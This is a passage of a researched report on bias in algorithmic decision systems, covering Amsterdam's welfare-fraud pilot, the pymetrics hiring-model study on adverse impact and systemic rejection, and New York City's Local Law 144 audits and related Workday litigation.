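The pilot ran from April to August 2023, although Lighthouse says it began in June. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) cites the city's final evaluation, which found that the model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408, or 26%. Applicants could opt out, but none did. Staff reviewed each flagged application using a six-question checklist before deciding whether to send it to an enforcement specialist.

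Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Dutch nationals were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, as were applicants with children compared with those without.

The sources disagree about how well the model performed. Lighthouse found that investigations mostly increased, and that the chance of finding a case worth investigating barely changed from the caseworkers' process. Çapkurt reports that the city's evaluation found the model selected cases more effectively than the manual process, and Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research platform, records fewer false positives. A fair comparison would have needed caseworkers and the model to judge the same applications. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse's methodology the model fully replaced the old process,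 which left the city without a comparison from the same months. If the model did replace it, both findings are unreliable because they depend on caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

### Why the bias changed direction

Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low. The model was trained on records in which more than half of cases merited investigation, but far fewer did among the ordinary applicants in the pilot. That difference would explain why the model flagged too many people, and raising the threshold would have fixed that problem. But the difference does not readily explain why the extra flags fell on women and Dutch nationals.

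Chance could explain a good part of that. Suppose half of the 408 flags were wrong, roughly in line with the city's past investigations, and that equal numbers of men and women applied. A 22% gap then means about 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. If the model treated the sexes alike, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would still appear about 13% of the time. The city also compared several pairs of groups, which made it more likely that at least one pair would show a gap by chance.

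A change in the applicants is also a plausible explanation. The test applications were more than a year old by the time of the pilot. The weights corrected for the link between nationality and outcome in past investigations. If that link was weaker among the people who applied in 2023, the same weights could overcorrect and penalise Dutch applicants. However, the gap between men and women also reversed, even though the team reweighted only by nationality and not by sex. Reweighting could have caused that reversal indirectly, as it did with parents, but it is a less natural explanation for it.

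The earlier test may have been weaker than it looked. According to Lighthouse, investigators re-examined the applications that the original model had flagged. The reweighted model would have flagged a somewhat different set, with more Western applicants in it. Unless someone also re-examined the newly flagged applications, the city had to judge those flags by caseworkers' original decisions, which is the selective labels problem again. The finding of equal treatment would then have been least reliable for the people the reweighting affected.

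The staff's judgements may also have shaped the result. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged before it. A flag counts as wrong when an employee reviews the application and clears it. If employees are more inclined to clear women and Dutch nationals, those groups will show more false positives whether the model or a caseworker flags them. The first test showed the opposite pattern, but it used a different model and its re-examinations had no consequences.

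Telling these explanations apart would have required more data. De Koning and others on the team wanted to keep testing and refining the model for perhaps another 12 months. At the pilot's pace, that would have brought in about 3,800 applications. Under the assumptions above, this would have been enough to distinguish a true gap of 22% from chance more than half the time. But it would also have meant another year of investigating people based on a model that might be discriminating.

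### The argument over stopping

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city said it did so because it could not rule out bias "with certainty". Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The council agreed to the decision in April 2024. By then the city had spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

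Çapkurt, a law lecturer at Leiden and vice-chair of the commission that had approved the project, objects to the standard. She points out that nobody can ever exclude bias with certainty, so she thinks the city should have asked how much is acceptable and how to minimise it. The city's Court of Audit had made almost the same point weeks earlier, when it advised officials to discuss with the council how much certainty to aim for. The city executive accepted the advice in its reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023). It added that a well-designed algorithm can be less biased than caseworkers, and that caseworkers' bias is at least as hard to detect.

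Some of those involved thought the city held the model to a standard it had never applied to its staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because it returned applicants to a process that had its own biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, noted that nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. Since the caseworkers' errors fell on the same groups as the model's errors in the pilot, ending the pilot probably did little to help women and Dutch nationals.

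A better test result would not have satisfied the critics either. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, agreed that the existing process discriminated and said the council had always thought so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with benefits that lag behind the cost of living and with its distrust of claimants. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, argued that equal results for people with a migration background as a whole could conceal unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. Nobody could check every such combination. In November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project because the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk of automating unequal treatment.

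De Zwart's point about combinations applies to caseworkers too, as Berkers observed. His point about necessity is harder to answer, because the evidence for the model's benefits was still disputed after the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, objected to who had made the choices. Officials told the council about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin, after they had settled what would count as bias. Bodaar, who had supported the project, told reporters in 2025 that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again.

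### Rotterdam and France

Amsterdam at least knew about these problems because it had measured them. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored welfare recipients for possible fraud and investigated those with the highest scores (*rotterdam risk score*). Lighthouse's 2023 investigation found the model biased against women, parents and people who were not native speakers of Dutch, among others. Experts told Lighthouse that the model was only marginally better than picking people at random, according to Global Voices' *Undertones* (2023). Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. CNAF, the French social security agency, confirmed that it had never audited its own model for bias.

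Rotterdam's internal auditors concluded that the model's developers had thought carefully about preventing bias, according to the city's account in a written answer to questions in the lower house of the Dutch parliament. The answer mentions that the inputs did not include nationality. It also cites the Rotterdam Court of Audit's example of speaking ability as a feature that can point to a person's origin. A list of inputs is not enough to establish whom a model flags. Amsterdam's model also had no field for nationality, but its first version wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as others.

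Rotterdam's system was also much harder for outsiders to examine than Amsterdam's. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes a two-year effort to get the training data, model file and code. Amsterdam handed over its code and documents at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the reporters sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* says this arrangement was the first of its kind, as far as the newsroom knows.

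The method requires some trust, since officials could in principle have altered the numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign that they had, but the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. The totals also covered eight groupings separately, such as sex, Dutch citizenship and parenthood, so they could not show how the model treated migrant women, the example de Zwart had raised.

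## Hiring models that looked fair on average but not job by job

Combined results can also hide unequal treatment when one company supplies hiring models for hundreds of jobs. From December 2018 to December 2022, the vendor pymetrics scored 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Its recommendations passed the usual US test for adverse impact when all positions were combined. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, tested the positions separately and found dozens that failed.

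### How game scores become recommendations

People who apply to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games, which aim to measure traits such as processing speed, altruism and planning ability. In one game, the way players pop balloons indicates how much risk they tolerate. The software turns each person's play into numerical features. The model never receives a name, a CV or a field for race or sex.

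pymetrics trains its models on each client's own staff. At least 50 current employees in the role play the games, and their results serve as positive examples. The negative examples are random profiles from the company's database of past players. The training procedure looks for patterns of play that separate the two sets, and the finished model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1 for how closely they resemble the employees. In the study, a score above 0.5 counts as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend".

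The target variable is therefore resemblance to the employer's current employees, which is a proxy for being good at the job. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* that clients are supposed to pick high performers and supply data on their performance. But clients can only pick from people they have hired. If few of those people are Black, the model has few examples of how successful Black employees play the games.

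On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, too many for recruiters to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection. They did not see whom the employers interviewed or hired.

pymetrics knew that such models could disadvantage some groups and tried to prevent it. Before releasing a model, its staff ran it on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. They searched for the combination of game features that best identified the client's employees while keeping every group's impact ratio above 0.8. If no combination worked, the company did not release a model.

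### Testing each position

Bommasani and colleagues used the usual definition of adverse impact, an impact ratio below 0.8 with a statistically significant gap in selection rates. They checked significance with a z-test, which divides the gap by the typical size of a gap due to chance:

z = (s_top − s_g) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_g + 1/n_top)]

Here s_g is the group's selection rate and n_g is its number of applicants. s_top and n_top are the same figures for the group with the highest selection rate, and p is the selection rate of the two groups combined. A z of at least 1.96 counts as significant.

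Suppose a model recommends 36 of 60 white applicants (60%) and 8 of 20 Black applicants (40%) for a position. The impact ratio is 0.67, but z is only 1.56, too low for the position to count. With the same rates and ten times as many applicants, z would be 4.9. The model may therefore be treating applicants unequally even when a position with few applicants isn't counted.

Testing hundreds of positions creates the opposite problem. If 772 models all treated Black and white applicants alike, about 19 would still show a significant gap against Black applicants by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Each test has a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and sets stricter limits for the smaller ones. With 772 tests, the limit for the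 tenth smallest p-value is 0.05 × 10/772, or about 0.0006. The correction accepts the result with the largest p-value that is within its limit, along with every result ranked before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to 5% or less.

The table gives the results after this correction. It covers only positions where at least 30 applicants stated their race, so the 10.6% for Black applicants is a share of 772 positions, not all 1,746.

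| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate, all positions pooled | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 6 (0.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Recommendations lost there | 11,513 | 29,320 | 647 | 1,519 |

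The pooled rates for Black and white applicants give an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes comfortably. Yet a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact against them. That share is much larger than 10.6% partly because the z-test detects gaps more easily in positions with many applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, reports that 26% of Black applicants were affected, but that figure is the share of applications. About 31% of Black applicants and 19% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their group.

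The last row of the table shows how many more people from each group the models would have recommended at the most selected group's rate. For Black applicants, this is 29 more recommendations per 100 applications to the 82 positions. These gaps are much larger than a narrow failure to reach four-fifths would produce.

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136. Bommasani and colleagues think the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can choose which employers to investigate.

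Differences by sex were small, with only 17 positions having adverse impact against women and one against men. When the researchers combined race and sex, however, 44% of Black women's applications and 35% of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact against their group. These figures are not directly comparable with the 25.9% for all Black applicants, because each group is now compared with the best-performing of a larger number of groups, and that benchmark tends to be higher.

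About 60% of applicants have no race on record. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, which may explain much of the missing data. Bommasani and colleagues expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, since they could not count the people who gave no race or test the positions with too little data. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because employers that allowed the question may differ from those that did not.

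A failed test also doesn't show that an employer broke US law, because the study applies a US standard to hiring around the world. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, more than half gave no country, and the most common city in the data was London.

### What pooling conceals

Suppose hiring models recommend 80 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for job A, and 20 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 white applicants for job B. Pooled, each group gets 100 recommendations from 200 applications, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But for job B, the rate for Black applicants is only 0.4 times the rate for white applicants, and for job A, the rate for white applicants is 0.625 times the rate for Black applicants. Both gaps are statistically significant (z = 4.4). A Black applicant rejected for job B doesn't benefit from the higher recommendation rate for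 Black applicants to job A.

In an interview with Smith (2026) in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, described a model that over-selects a group for warehouse jobs and under-selects it for finance jobs as "roughly the pattern we found". The table suggests a milder pattern. Only four positions had adverse impact against white applicants, which means few real jobs looked like job A.

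Pooling can also hide adverse impact when no job favours Black applicants, for example by diluting the jobs with low impact ratios among the rest. If the ratios of individual jobs average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, about one job in six falls below 0.8 (assuming a bell-shaped spread), even though the average looks fine.

Pooling results across jobs can also hide a disparity when Black and white applicants apply to different jobs. Suppose a model recommends 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants for job C, and 40% and 30% for job D. The impact ratio is 0.75 for both jobs. If 200 white applicants split evenly between the jobs, the model recommends 60% of them. If 180 of 200 Black applicants choose job C, where the model recommends more people, and the other 20 choose job D, it recommends 57% of them, so the pooled ratio is 0.95.

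In the pymetrics data, the recommendations that Black applicants lost at the 82 positions equal 7.4 percentage points when spread over all their applications, but the gap between the pooled Black and white rates is only 5.8 points. Other positions must therefore have offset part of the loss, because Black applicants did slightly better there, applied more often to jobs with high selection rates, or both. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

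Bommasani and colleagues argue that the pooled test is at best an incomplete reading of the federal guidelines, which were written to identify discrimination by a single employer and assess it job by job. But New York City's guidance to auditors may call for pooled data. Testing by position also isn't always possible, because more than half of the 1,746 positions had too little data on race for the researchers to test whether the models disadvantaged Black applicants. A pooled figure still helps to show whether a vendor's models disadvantage a group overall, as long as nobody uses it to conclude that a model is fair for a particular job.

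### Why debiased models still failed

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University had audited pymetrics in the summer of 2020. The company paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the auditors received all the money before delivering their findings. They kept the right to publish unfavourable results. Four pymetrics employees are co-authors of the paper, but it states that they did not materially write or alter the audit's methods or results.

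The auditors read the source code and the files from seven completed models, along with the data for one of them. They confirmed that the code calculated impact ratios correctly and that the models did not use race or sex as inputs. They also tried and failed to get a biased model past the checks by rigging the data on a client's employees. The software did not stop data scientists from skipping the checks, but staff had to answer more than 100 questions and have a second data scientist review the work. The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

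Both studies can be right, because they tested the models on different people. The 2020 audit used the bias group, while Bommasani and colleagues looked at the people who actually applied for each job. Suppose a model selects people who take risks, and half the Black players and half the white players in the bias group do so. The model passes with a ratio of 1.0. A bank then uses it to screen applicants, and 70% of the white applicants but 45% of the Black applicants take risks, perhaps because the two groups heard about the job in different ways. The same model's ratio is now 0.64.

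Wilson and colleagues warned that the checks might be flawed if the bias group did not represent job applicants, and said they could not test this directly. They took some reassurance from pymetrics's claim that it also tested live models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but they had agreed with the company to leave those later checks out of the audit. Regular checks of each position against the same standard should have caught many of the 82. Bommasani and colleagues do not report whether pymetrics found or replaced any of them, so it is unclear whether the checks came too late, used a different standard or did not work.

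The games may also supply proxies for race. Wilson and colleagues compared 64 game features between each pair of five racial and ethnic groups in one client's data. Between 17.5% and 33.4% of the comparisons showed a significant difference, depending on the statistical test. Bana guesses that the models pick up such differences. Her example is the balloon game, because risk can look very different to someone living in poverty. She also suspects that the employees used for training were not very diverse. Neither explanation has been tested, and the study has no causal evidence.

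The paper also doesn't test the models without debiasing, so the company's efforts may have prevented worse results. It doesn't compare the models with the recruiters or tests they replaced, either. Stanford HAI's claim, in its summary, that the tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence. The nearest comparison in the paper is an earlier experiment with fictitious applicants, which estimated that there was discrimination against people with distinctively Black names in 7% of positions. That experiment used a different method and covered different employers, so it doesn't show whether pymetrics was better or worse than ordinary hiring.

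pymetrics gave the researchers its data voluntarily and had no power to veto their results. Their agreement allowed the company to start fixing any problems before publication and to have the paper describe those efforts, but the paper mentions none. Harver (2022) bought the company in August 2022, promoting it as "the leader in unbiased soft skills assessments". Harver did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*. The data end a few months after the sale, so they cannot show how Harver's current models perform.

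### Rejection by every employer

A vendor with many clients can also turn the same person away repeatedly. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for any application in the next 330 days. If someone applies to four of its clients in that time, the models all use the same results. Bommasani and colleagues call it systemic rejection when a person is not recommended for any position they apply to.

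Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. Of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, 4% got none, or about 20 people. Some people would be rejected everywhere even if every decision were independent, so the researchers calculated how many. In that case, the chance of being rejected everywhere is the product of the rejection rates at each position. If every position rejected 42% of its applicants, the average in the data, the chance would be 0.42⁴, or 3.1%, for four applications and about 0.02% for ten.

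The study's own baseline uses the actual rejection rates of the positions each person chose. Systemic rejection was more common than this baseline at every number of applications examined. A few cases arose because 42 models served positions at more than one company, so a person who applied to two positions that used the same model got the same score twice. Very few people did this, so most of the excess must come from different models that score the same game results in similar ways.

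The shared vendor is not the only possible cause. An applicant who lacks a skill that most employers want will be rejected by many of them, even if they all screen applicants separately. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used a correspondence study, an experiment in which researchers send employers fictitious applications and count the replies. The economists Kline, Rose and Walters had sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and the same main traits, such as race, sex and club memberships, as coming from one person. The share of these "people" who got no reply from any company was close to what would be expected if the companies decided independently. Among those with four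 applications, it was 28.9%, against an expected 33.3%. Across all numbers of applications, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The contrast is weaker evidence than it seems. The economists had made the fictitious applicants about equally appealing, so there were few strong or weak candidates for the companies to agree on. Real applicants vary much more, so unrelated employers would probably agree about them more often than the baseline predicts. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to several employers with different vendors. Without one, the study shows that pymetrics's decisions were correlated, but not how much of the correlation comes from employers sharing a vendor.

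A simulation shows more clearly what the correlation means for applicants. The models always give the same score for the same game results, so pymetrics could calculate how 939 randomly chosen applicants would have fared with each of 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant.

But people do not apply for every job, so the researchers drew models at random only from those linked to a person's actual applications by at least one shared applicant, an average of 145 models per person. An applicant then needed 25 applications to bring the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In the real data, 84% of people sent only one application to a pymetrics client.

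Other vendors have a wider reach. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 and eight of the ten largest US federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms, according to figures Bommasani and colleagues cite. It is unknown whether HireVue's models also reject the same people repeatedly, and results from games may not apply to its assessments.

### Who has to find out

Under US law, evidence of adverse impact can start a case but does not decide it. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, writes that any screening device should be judged by whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows, a former EEOC chair, calls traditional civil rights law one of the few ways to hold anyone accountable for automated hiring, though the Office of Legal Counsel now disputes much of the law on unequal effects. The pymetrics data cannot be used to apply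 her standard because they do not include how well people did the job. They also do not show whether an equally useful model with less adverse impact was available.

Vendors' legal liability is also unsettled. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants accuse Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, of discrimination. HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* reported in June 2026 that a federal judge was considering whether the company could be liable under California law for how its algorithms filter candidates for employers.

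Systemic rejection is even harder to challenge. The people it affects need not share a protected trait, and the EEOC's workforce statistics can't be used to link one person's applications to different employers, though a vendor's records can. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to consider using their powers to get these records, and legislators to consider giving researchers a right of access, as the European Union has done for large online platforms. They worry that their findings will make other vendors less willing to share data.

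Employers can test their models on each of their own jobs without waiting for new laws. The results surprised Bana because pymetrics had published audits, and she thinks buyers tend to take an audit at face value. She advises employers to find out whom their model screens out for each job, and ideally to let a random sample of applicants through regardless of score. An employer that hired some of these applicants could learn how people the model would have rejected perform at work, evidence of a kind missing from Amsterdam's investigation records. The employer would have to repeat the test as the job changed, and a small employer might need years to collect enough cases.

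## New York City's compulsory bias audits for hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that screen people with certain software to have an outside auditor calculate impact ratios every year, and to publish them. The city was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial software. Employers have published few audits, and the law's definition of the software makes it hard to tell whether few employers need one or many are ignoring the law.

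### What the law requires

The law, passed in 2021 as New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, covers "automated employment decision tools". These are programs based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produce a score, classification or recommendation and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, narrowed the definition in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Under the rule, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

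The weighting test depends on the employer's procedures as well as the software. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, the law covers the tool. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the interview, the law no longer covers the tool, although the software is the same and applicants may notice no difference.

The job must be based at an office in the city at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. The law also covers employment agencies in the city. It does not cover software that searches CV databases or chooses whom to invite to apply, because a person becomes a candidate only by applying for a specific job.

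The employer or agency, not the vendor, is responsible for the audit, according to DCWP's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). A vendor may commission an audit for its customers to use. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.

For tools that select people or sort them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Hispanic women. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

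The scoring rate can miss a gap at the cutoff the employer uses. Suppose an employer scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women and interviews the top 200. If 500 of each sex score above the median, the published impact ratio is 1.0. But if 150 of the top 200 are men, the employer interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33.

Before using the tool, the employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, including the audit date, the data source, and each group's numbers, rates and impact ratios. It must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative process, but the employer does not have to offer one.

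The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, as does each failure to notify a candidate.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. The department's guidance confirms that the law requires no particular action after a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply. One worked example in the rule is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" and has an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women, although the sample includes only 12 of them. An employer could publish those results and still comply with the law. The required calculations also don't measure whether the score predicts job performance.

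The law also leaves out age and disability, because it takes its categories from a federal workforce report that covers only sex and race or ethnicity. Groves and colleagues studied the public comments and found that industry lobbying helped shape both the definition of a covered tool and this narrow list of traits.

### Whose data the auditor uses

An audit must normally be based on records of the tool's real use, but these can come from several employers, which need not have been hiring for the same type of job. An employer that has never used the tool may rely entirely on other employers' records. One that has used it may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records, and the rule sets no minimum share of the pool for them. A published ratio can therefore look acceptable while the tool has adverse impact at a particular employer or in a particular job, as the pymetrics data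 showed.

In the rule's example of pooling, a vendor gives an auditor records from "multiple employers" on 2,571 applicants of known sex and race. The impact ratio is 0.84 for Black applicants and 0.806 for Black men, who are compared with white men. The gap between Black and white men is statistically significant by the z-test used in the pymetrics study (z = 2.5), but the city does not require auditors to run such a test. Only Native American women fall below 0.8, at 0.789. An auditor may leave out their impact ratio because there are only 17 of them, less than 2% of the data.

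If there are too few records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data. The department requires the summary to explain how these data were produced, but has set no other requirements for producing them.

Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the department forbids auditors to infer it. The summary must give the number of these people but need not give how many of them the tool selected. Leaving them out of the ratio can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 225 of 500 Black applicants whose race is known. The ratio of the Black selection rate to the white rate is 0.90. Another 500 applicants gave no race. If 300 of them are Black and the tool selected 75, and the other 200 are white and it selected 100, the ratio for all applicants is 0.75.

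In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues found that the tools in the published audits could often violate the four-fifths rule, depending on how applicants with missing demographic data had fared. This does not show that the tools do violate it, since those applicants could also have done better than the rest.

### How many audits researchers found

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers. About five months after enforcement began, 18 employers (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) had posted a notice to candidates. Nearly all the impact ratios in those audits were above 0.8.

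Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and were not limited to a fixed list of employers. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports, which covered 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) had one, while more than 98% used applicant tracking software, according to an industry report. The law may not cover all of these companies. Such software often includes automated assessment, but a company can use it just to store applications, and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

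The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central register. Some audits were on careers pages, and others were among privacy policies or on auditors' sites. Employers and auditors also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so only someone who had saved the earlier version could check whether a tool had improved. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it, so they had to exclude it.

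### Why a missing audit is uninterpretable

An outsider who finds no posted audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." The employer may not use such software, or may have decided that its software falls outside the definition. It may not know about the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have had an audit but kept the results private or posted them somewhere hard to find.

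Only 18 of the 391 employers published an audit, but that count doesn't show how many broke the law. The rate of compliance with the duty to publish was 100% if only those 18 used a covered tool, but 6% if 300 did. The employers' websites don't show how many used one. A survey of how many companies use AI in hiring wouldn't either, because coverage depends on how much weight each employer gives the tool's output.

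Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had also led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. For those employers, a missing audit reflects a change in behaviour caused by the law, but that change did not necessarily make their hiring fairer.

The same discretion makes the published ratios hard to interpret. An employer that sees a ratio of 0.6 has good reason not to publish it, because applicants could use it in a discrimination claim. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine at $547,500 a year, based on one violation a day, and note that a federal case or a private lawsuit can cost much more. The employer can also give the score less weight, so that the law no longer covers the tool. High ratios in the published audits may therefore reflect which employers published,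 so readers cannot assume they are typical of hiring software in the city.

### How the city enforced it

The department has relied mainly on complaints. In June 2025, then-commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told a council committee that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill that gap and had not received many complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). Applicants rarely know whether software scored them, let alone how much the score counted, which makes it hard for them to complain.

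In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received only two complaints about these tools in that period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). One reason may be that complaints didn't reach it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline advised one test caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

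The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's check of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where the department had found one problem. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. The department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or asked the city's technology office for help with them.

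That comparison is good evidence that the department's reviews were weak, but it can't reliably show how many employers break the law. The 17 are potential violations, and one company may account for several. Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had found the 32 companies through the audits those companies had published, so the check left out every employer that hadn't published one.

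Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could act on its own initiative. The law's text at least partly supports the Comptroller, since it lets the city's lawyers go to court to correct any violation and does not mention complaints.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. The lack of evidence shows little, because the law's design makes non-compliance hard to detect. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to route complaints properly, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations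 without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

The department has changed more in 2026 than the law has. Samuel Levine, former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner, and the mayor gave the department a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale predicts more ambitious investigations and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Levine set out an AI strategy in the autumn that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

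The council has also ordered a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees (New York City Council, 2026, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*). A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the department to take complaints and recommend enforcement. None of these measures changes the test for which tools the law covers, adds age or disability to the audits, or sets a pass mark. In August, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described the original audit duties.

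### Suing the vendor

Applicants who think software has treated them unfairly can sue instead. The best-known case, *Mobley v. Workday*, is largely about age, which a New York audit does not have to cover. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reported that in May 2025 a federal court in California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, even though the applicants had sought different jobs at different companies.

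Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not applicants, sue over unequal effects. HR Dive reported that two federal appeals courts had taken that view. Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On 22 June 2026 Lin dismissed part of the case but let the claims under California's employment discrimination law proceed, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from California (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). MLex's *US judge finds Workday must face Calif. discrimination claims* (2026) reports that applicants from outside the state can therefore rely on California law too, and that claims under federal disability law also continue. These rulings determine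 which claims can go ahead, not whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone.

Litigation could still reveal much more than a published audit. In discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, applicants might obtain individual scores, ages and outcomes, along with the vendor's internal tests. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday give applicants its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the order in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

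The court also found that Workday did not control the applicant data that its customers stored with it. The court based this finding almost entirely on the wording of Workday's contracts, according to CDF Labor Law (2026). The applicants may have to seek the data from each employer separately. Workday did have to produce records about its own workforce that it keeps for federal agencies. One of these is the federal report from which New York took its categories, so it covers race and sex but not age.

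New York and the California court have created opposite incentives. An employer covered by Local Law 144 has to publish its audit results, which gives it a reason not to look for bias. A vendor that tests through its lawyers may be able to keep the results from the people suing it, so it can test for bias without much risk, but the public learns nothing. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires no audit, but courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives the employer a reason both to test and to disclose.

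### Whether unequal outcomes should count

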